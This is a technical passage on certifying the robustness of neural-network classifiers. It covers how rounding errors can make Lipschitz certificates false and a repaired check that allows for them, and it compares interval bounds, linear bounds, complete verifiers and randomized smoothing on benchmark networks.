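A Lipschitz certificate usually leaves some spare distance between the certified region and the boundary, while a complete verifier leaves none. Murray tested whether this distance is enough to offset the rounding errors. For a certificate at x to be false, the rounding errors in the margins at x and at some nearby x' must together exceed the amount by which x passed the check plus the amount by which K × e overestimates the real fall in the margin.

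The first search was for any false certificate from Tobler's certifier, using inputs chosen close to the decision boundary. It found 30 for each of the MNIST, Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. Their radii were only about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 in float32, and about 0.0004 to 0.009 in float16, which keeps 11 binary digits.

The second search started from certified test images at the usual radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. It found no false certificates for the ordinary networks. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters in practice for networks like these.

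Murray then altered the networks' biases, the constants added in each layer. The alteration barely affects the network in real arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images. The search now refuted certificates for ordinary test images:

| Altered network | L_2 radius | Refuted certificates | Share of certified images |
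|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds because the search is incomplete. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz constants, so a certifier based on exact real arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from the originals. Anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted source needs a check that accounts for rounding.

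### A check that allows for rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The network is robust at x if, for every competing class j,

margin_j > K_(2,j) × e + E_centre + E_ball.

Here margin_j is the difference between the logits that the network actually computes at x. E_centre bounds the rounding error in this margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input in the ball. The proof compares x with another input x' in the ball:

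1. The computed margin at x' is at least the real-number margin at x' minus E_ball.
2. The real-number margin at x' is at least the real-number margin at x minus K_(2,j) × e.
3. The real-number margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus E_centre.

These steps show that the computed margin at x' is positive whenever the check passes. The Lipschitz constant may be global or local.

To find the allowances, the certifier follows two numbers through the layers. The first, r, bounds the L_2 norm of a layer's input in real arithmetic. The second, D, bounds the distance between that input and the one the network computes. For E_ball, r starts as the L_2 norm of x plus e, and D starts at 0 because the network receives the input exactly. A ReLU layer with n inputs, weight matrix W and biases b then gives

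new r = norm(W) × r + norm(b)

new D = norm(W) × D + k × norm(|W|) × (r + D),

plus small terms for rounding the biases and for numbers too small for the format. The matrix |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and k is about (n + 1) × 2^-24 in float32. E_centre uses the same formulas with e = 0.

The two norms can differ greatly. Positive and negative products can cancel in a sum without their rounding errors cancelling. For the earlier 1,024 by 1,024 orthogonal matrix with entries of 1/32 or -1/32, norm(W) is 1 and norm(|W|) is 32.

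A similar formula for the last layer uses r and D to calculate an error in each margin. The certifier must also prove that, for any input in the ball, no number in the calculation can exceed the largest value the format can store.

In the example network at (2, 1), with e = 0.5 and K = sqrt(2), the margin of 2 must exceed 0.707 plus a rounding allowance of about 0.000007, so the repair has almost no effect. For the altered networks, the allowance is so large that the repaired check certifies nothing at the usual radii. The repaired check also rejected every false certificate that the search found near the decision boundary.

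### The cost at float32

The allowances assume the worst case in every layer and can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, a user can tighten them by also running the network in float64. The difference between the two runs at x, plus a very small bound on the float64 error, bounds the float32 error at x. The float64 run also gives the norm of each layer's output. Adding to each norm the furthest a perturbation could move that output gives a smaller r for the whole ball.

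The table shows certified robust accuracy with and without the rounding allowance. HIGGS is a particle physics task with 28 measurements per example, and the two EMNIST tasks involve handwritten characters.

| Network | L_2 radius | Real arithmetic | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
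| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 units per layer | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

CIFAR-10 loses by far the most, mainly because its inputs are large relative to the radius. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one point. Rounding errors grow with the L_2 norm of the input, while the Lipschitz term K × e grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input has a norm of 29.2, or 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The average rounding allowance is 1.09 times the Lipschitz term on CIFAR-10 and only 0.08 times on EMNIST. CIFAR-10's first layer also adds up 3,072 products per unit instead of 784, which makes k about four times larger.

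Murray's search found no false certificates for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at this radius, so the drop from 35.95% to 27.52% is better attributed to requiring a proof that covers rounding.

Wider layers increase the loss in certified inputs. On HIGGS, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although with the float64 measurements it was at most 1.4 points. The number format has an even larger effect. The repair lost no certificates in float64, while the check certified no inputs in float16.

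Other ways of accounting for rounding can lose more certified accuracy. DeepPoly, a verifier that encloses each unit between linear functions, adds a rounding error to every product in its analysis, and these errors build up through the layers. Across the five image networks, it kept 99.6% of its real-arithmetic certified accuracy on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70.0% on the others, even though Murray's comparison undercounted its float32 rounding. The Lipschitz check kept 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the other four networks.

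Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the verifier ESBMC in its basic setting solved 162 of 912 tasks correctly and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. In the same setting, the tool PeSCo wrongly reported ten programs as safe.

### What the theory leaves out

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks. The theory also covers other activations that introduce no rounding, such as the absolute value, and probably convolutions. Sigmoid and tanh, residual connections and separate batch normalisation layers would each need an extra error term. A version for L_infinity is future work.

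The theorem also assumes that each floating-point operation rounds to the nearest number in the stated format, though its error bound allows a layer to add up its products in any order. Some software, such as TensorFlow in float32, instead replaces extremely small results with zero. Murray extends the theory to this case on paper, but not yet in Rocq. The theory still does not cover processors that combine several operations before rounding or mix formats within one calculation. This matters for large networks such as LipNeXt, which can run in 16-bit arithmetic.

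Szász and colleagues built networks whose predictions change with the number format or the order of addition. Every verifier they tested certified some of these networks incorrectly. They conclude that a guarantee for a deployed network must specify the hardware and software that run it.

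## Precision against range of application

A Lipschitz certificate takes only milliseconds to check, even with an allowance for rounding. Other methods take longer and often prove more robustness, but how much more depends on the network, the norm and the training.

### How surveys class Lipschitz methods

Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by the kind of guarantee they give. A Boolean guarantee is a proof or a counterexample. An approximate guarantee bounds the answer from one side, and an anytime guarantee bounds it from both sides and keeps narrowing the gap. A statistical guarantee gives a stated error tolerance instead of a proof.

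Lipschitz methods fall into several of these classes. The layer product gives an approximate guarantee. The sawtooth search of Ruan and colleagues gives an anytime guarantee, and the survey places it among methods with converging bounds. Under statistical guarantees, the survey lists the estimation of Lipschitz constants by extreme value theory, which is the basis of CLEVER. This classification is generous, because CLEVER gives no bound on how often its score exceeds the true distance.

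Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, classify 39 works by how each specifies the property, simplifies the problem and reasons about it. They cover only fully connected networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units, and include work on robust training only if its methods can verify a given specification. These limits exclude most of the large convolutional networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, for which Lipschitz bounds are now most useful.

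Brau and colleagues classify methods by whether they make a network more robust, certify its robustness, or both. In their comparison, formal verification only certifies robustness, adversarial training only improves it, and Lipschitz-bounded networks do both. Randomized smoothing also does both, but its certificates are probabilistic.

None of these schemes measures precision. Lipschitz bounds are known to be loose on ordinary networks, where the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be many orders of magnitude too large. Determining whether they are also loose on networks trained for the bound requires comparing methods on the same networks.

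### Intervals and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation stores a centre and a half-width for every unit. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns the centres c into Wc + b and the half-widths h into |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU replaces any negative end of an interval with 0. The calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network.

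For L_infinity perturbations, interval bounds are never looser than the bound from the layer product. If each value entering a layer can move at most t from its value at the original input, each output can move at most R × t, where R is the layer's largest row sum of absolute weights. ReLU never increases a distance, so after the last layer the interval bound is at most the layer product times the radius. It is often much smaller, because each unit uses its own row sum and units that stay off contribute nothing.

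Over the L_infinity ball of radius 0.5 around (2, 1), the example network's units relu(x1) and relu(x2) lie in [1.5, 2.5] and [0.5, 1.5], and the other two units are 0. Interval bounds therefore place the first logit in [2, 4], which is its exact range. The layer product is 4, which gives the wider range 3 ± 4 × 0.5, or [1, 5]. The second logit is always 1, so the interval bounds prove robustness with a margin of at least 1, while the layer product cannot rule out a tie.

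Interval bounds lose precision when units depend on the same input. At radius 1.2, x2 lies between -0.2 and 2.2, so relu(x2) can reach 2.2 and relu(-x2) can reach 0.2. The interval bound adds the two maxima, although no single input produces both.

Linear bound propagation, the method behind Fast-Lin, tracks this dependence by tracing the margin back to the inputs before taking the worst case, so opposing contributions can cancel. The lower of the two lines around each undecided ReLU may have any slope from 0 to 1. Fast-Lin fixes this slope with a formula, while α-CROWN improves it by gradient ascent. The table compares the ranges of the first logit in the example.

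| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product, K_infinity = 4 | [1, 5] | [-1.8, 7.8] |
| Exact constant, K_infinity = 2 | [2, 4] | [0.6, 5.4] |
| Intervals | [2, 4] | [0.8, 5.6] |
| Linear bounds, Fast-Lin slopes | [2, 4] | [0.63, 5.4] |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | [2, 4] | [0.8, 5.4] |
| True range | [2, 4] | [0.8, 5.4] |

At radius 1.2, the best linear bounds are tighter than the interval given by even the exact Lipschitz constant, because a Lipschitz interval always extends equally far in both directions.

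Intervals lose their advantage under L_2. The earlier 1,024 by 1,024 orthogonal matrix preserves the L_2 length of every perturbation, but the absolute values in each of its rows sum to 32, so each such layer can make the intervals 32 times wider.

### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier for ReLU networks starts with bounds like these and splits the problem into cases where they are inconclusive. In the example at radius 1.2, it would treat x2 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 0 separately. The first logit is linear in each case, so both bounds are exact, and the verifier finds the input (0.8, 0), where the logits are 0.8 and 1. This counterexample proves that the network is not robust at that radius, which a failed Lipschitz check cannot do.

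In a large network, the number of cases can double with every undecided unit. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, therefore computes linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It adds each on-or-off assumption to the bounds as a constraint and uses further inequalities to rule out combinations that cannot occur. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track of the 2026 competition.

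The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The verifier proved all 18 of the network's properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. These properties range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, so proving all 18 does not give a certified accuracy for whole L_infinity balls. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same network as the previous year's largest.

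Results on smaller networks show more clearly where the difficulty lies:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three image datasets | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, small transformers | 0.07 to 0.08 million | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

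These are results for α,β-CROWN. The fully connected set contains nine networks, three of which were not trained for robustness. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tasks use networks trained with linear bounds and exclude images that those bounds alone could verify. The scores therefore measure performance on selected hard cases, not on a typical test set.

The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but they have no global Lipschitz constant, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants cannot certify them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. That result calls for caution because ACT gave ten faulty answers on other tasks. The task designers had also removed most images with known adversarial examples, which would have exposed false proofs.

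Even networks trained for verification have some inputs that take very long to check. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN on the full test sets for six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. Almost half of these, 1,433, came from one wide CIFAR-10 network at an L_infinity radius of 2/255. Running those 1,433 checks one after another on one machine would take more than 16 days. GloRo's Lipschitz check processed the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, though for a different network and for L_2.

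The competition also provides little information about norms other than L_infinity. Its robustness tasks limit each input coordinate separately, so the allowed inputs form a box, and a good score is not evidence that a tool handles L_2 balls equally well.

### Randomized smoothing is a Lipschitz method

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and needs no access to the network's weights. With Gaussian noise, the resulting classifier has a known L_2 Lipschitz constant after a change of scale, however irregular the original network is.

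Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p(x) the probability that the network predicts class c for a noisy copy of x. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and φ(t) for its density at t. The claim is that Φ^(-1)(p(x)) has an L_2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ:

1. Let h be 1 where the network predicts c and 0 elsewhere, and let g be a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Then p(x) is the average of h(x + σg).
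2. Move x in a direction u of length 1. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that p changes at the rate of 1/σ times the average of h(x + σg) × (u·g).
3. The number u·g is itself standard normal, and h averages p. The average in step 2 is therefore largest if h is 1 exactly when u·g is among its highest values, with total probability p. The average is then φ(Φ^(-1)(p)).
4. The slope of Φ^(-1) at p is 1/φ(Φ^(-1)(p)). Multiplying the two rates cancels φ and leaves at most 1/σ.

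If p is above 1/2, no other class can win while it stays above 1/2. On the new scale, 1/2 becomes 0, so the certified L_2 radius is

σ × Φ^(-1)(p).

This is the usual margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. Without the change of scale, the margin must be divided by the steepest possible slope of p, 0.399/σ, and the radius is only 0.61. The change of scale gives a larger radius because p can change only slowly when it is close to 1.

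The formula is exact for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. In the example network, the diamond lies entirely behind the line x1 + x2 = 1, so the second class gets fewer votes at (2, 1) than it would if that line were the boundary. The certified radius therefore exceeds 1.414, the true distance from (2, 1) to the original network's boundary. This is possible because smoothing creates a new classifier with a different boundary, and the certificate applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network.

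The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier uses samples to find a lower limit that is correct with a chosen probability. Suppose σ is 0.5, the permitted chance of error is 0.1%, and the network assigns every sample to the same class. With 1,000 samples, the lower limit on p is 0.9931 and the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 samples, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times more computation increases the largest possible radius by only about 55%. At this error rate, 10,000 certificates could include ten false ones on average.

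A 1-Lipschitz network needs one evaluation for both the prediction and the certificate. Smoothing can use almost any architecture, including transformers, but the network usually needs training on noisy images, since otherwise the votes are too divided to certify much.

### Lipschitz bounds and DeepPoly on the same networks

Murray compared the global layer product with DeepPoly's linear bounds on the five image networks, all trained with GloRo. The table shows certified robust accuracy before either method accounts for rounding in the network.

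| Network | L_2 radius | Lipschitz bound on the L_2 ball | DeepPoly on a smaller box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 97.09% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 49.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 41.26% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.46% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 54.54% |

The Lipschitz check took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, including the later allowance for rounding. DeepPoly took 104 to 631 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU in the configuration that matches these scores, and 92 to 547 milliseconds in the one Murray used for float32. The Lipschitz method also computes the spectral norms once per network, which took 5 to 91 seconds, or at most 4.8 milliseconds per input when spread over the test set.

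GloRo training favours the Lipschitz bound because it adjusts the weights to make the layer product tight, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary networks. The networks tested are also fully connected, and the three for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 have eight to twelve hidden layers. DeepPoly's enclosures can lose precision at every layer, so this depth may also have disadvantaged it.

The choice of region favours DeepPoly. Its software handles L_infinity regions, so Murray gave it the largest box that fits inside each L_2 ball. For CIFAR-10, this box lets each colour value change by only 0.65/255. A Lipschitz certificate for the ball also covers the box, so the two methods can be compared on the box. On Fashion MNIST, the Lipschitz bound certified at least 30 percentage points more than DeepPoly on this smaller region. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly was more precise on the box, but that doesn't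 establish which method would certify more on the whole ball.

The Lipschitz bound still leaves room for improvement on CIFAR-10. Counting misclassified images too, it certified 46.1% of the test set, and attacks found adversarial examples for at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were undecided, so a perfect verifier could certify up to that many more.

These results show that, with suitable training, a single global Lipschitz constant can certify more inputs than a method that analyses every unit for every input, so the approach is not always imprecise. The results don't show that it would match a complete verifier, which can split cases that DeepPoly leaves undecided.

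### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Norms | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | deterministic, incomplete | L_1, L_2 and L_infinity directly | one evaluation |
| Intervals | deterministic, incomplete | best suited to L_infinity | about two evaluations |
| Linear bounds | deterministic, incomplete | every L_p | 0.1 to 0.6 s in Murray's tests |
| Complete verifier | deterministic, complete given enough time | mainly tested on L_infinity | can exceed 1,000 s |
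| Gaussian smoothing | holds with a stated probability | L_2 directly | often thousands of evaluations |

For an ordinary ReLU network that can't be changed, the layer product is rarely useful except as a quick first check. It makes more sense to run an attack, then linear bounds, and then a complete verifier on the inputs that are still undecided. This works best for small networks or small radii, where few units can switch. Network size alone is a poor predictor of success, because α,β-CROWN proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters but could not verify any of the first ten images for the much smaller adversarially trained teacher network of Melis and colleagues. If many inputs to a small network need certificates in L_2, a global constant from LipSDP or ECLipsE may be better, because it only has to be computed once.

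If retraining is possible and the robustness requirement uses the L_2 norm, a Lipschitz-bounded network is the strongest deterministic choice. Smoothing is the alternative when the application needs an architecture without a good Lipschitz bound and can tolerate repeated evaluations and a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

The best method is different when robustness is required under the L_infinity norm. ReLU networks trained with interval bounds and checked by a complete verifier do best at small radii, while SortNet leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The convolutional networks in the competition's timing study fit this pattern, with certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of up to 66.0% at 2/255 and 35.5% at 8/255. Converting an L_2 certificate to an L_infinity one makes sense only if the required L_infinity radius is tiny.

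For a very large model, the choice of method depends on whether its developers can train it from scratch. If they can, an architecture such as LipNeXt gives deterministic L_2 certificates at two billion parameters, more than 14 times the size of the largest network in the verification competition. For an existing model of that size, smoothing is the most practical way to obtain certificates at useful radii, if the model classifies noisy inputs well.
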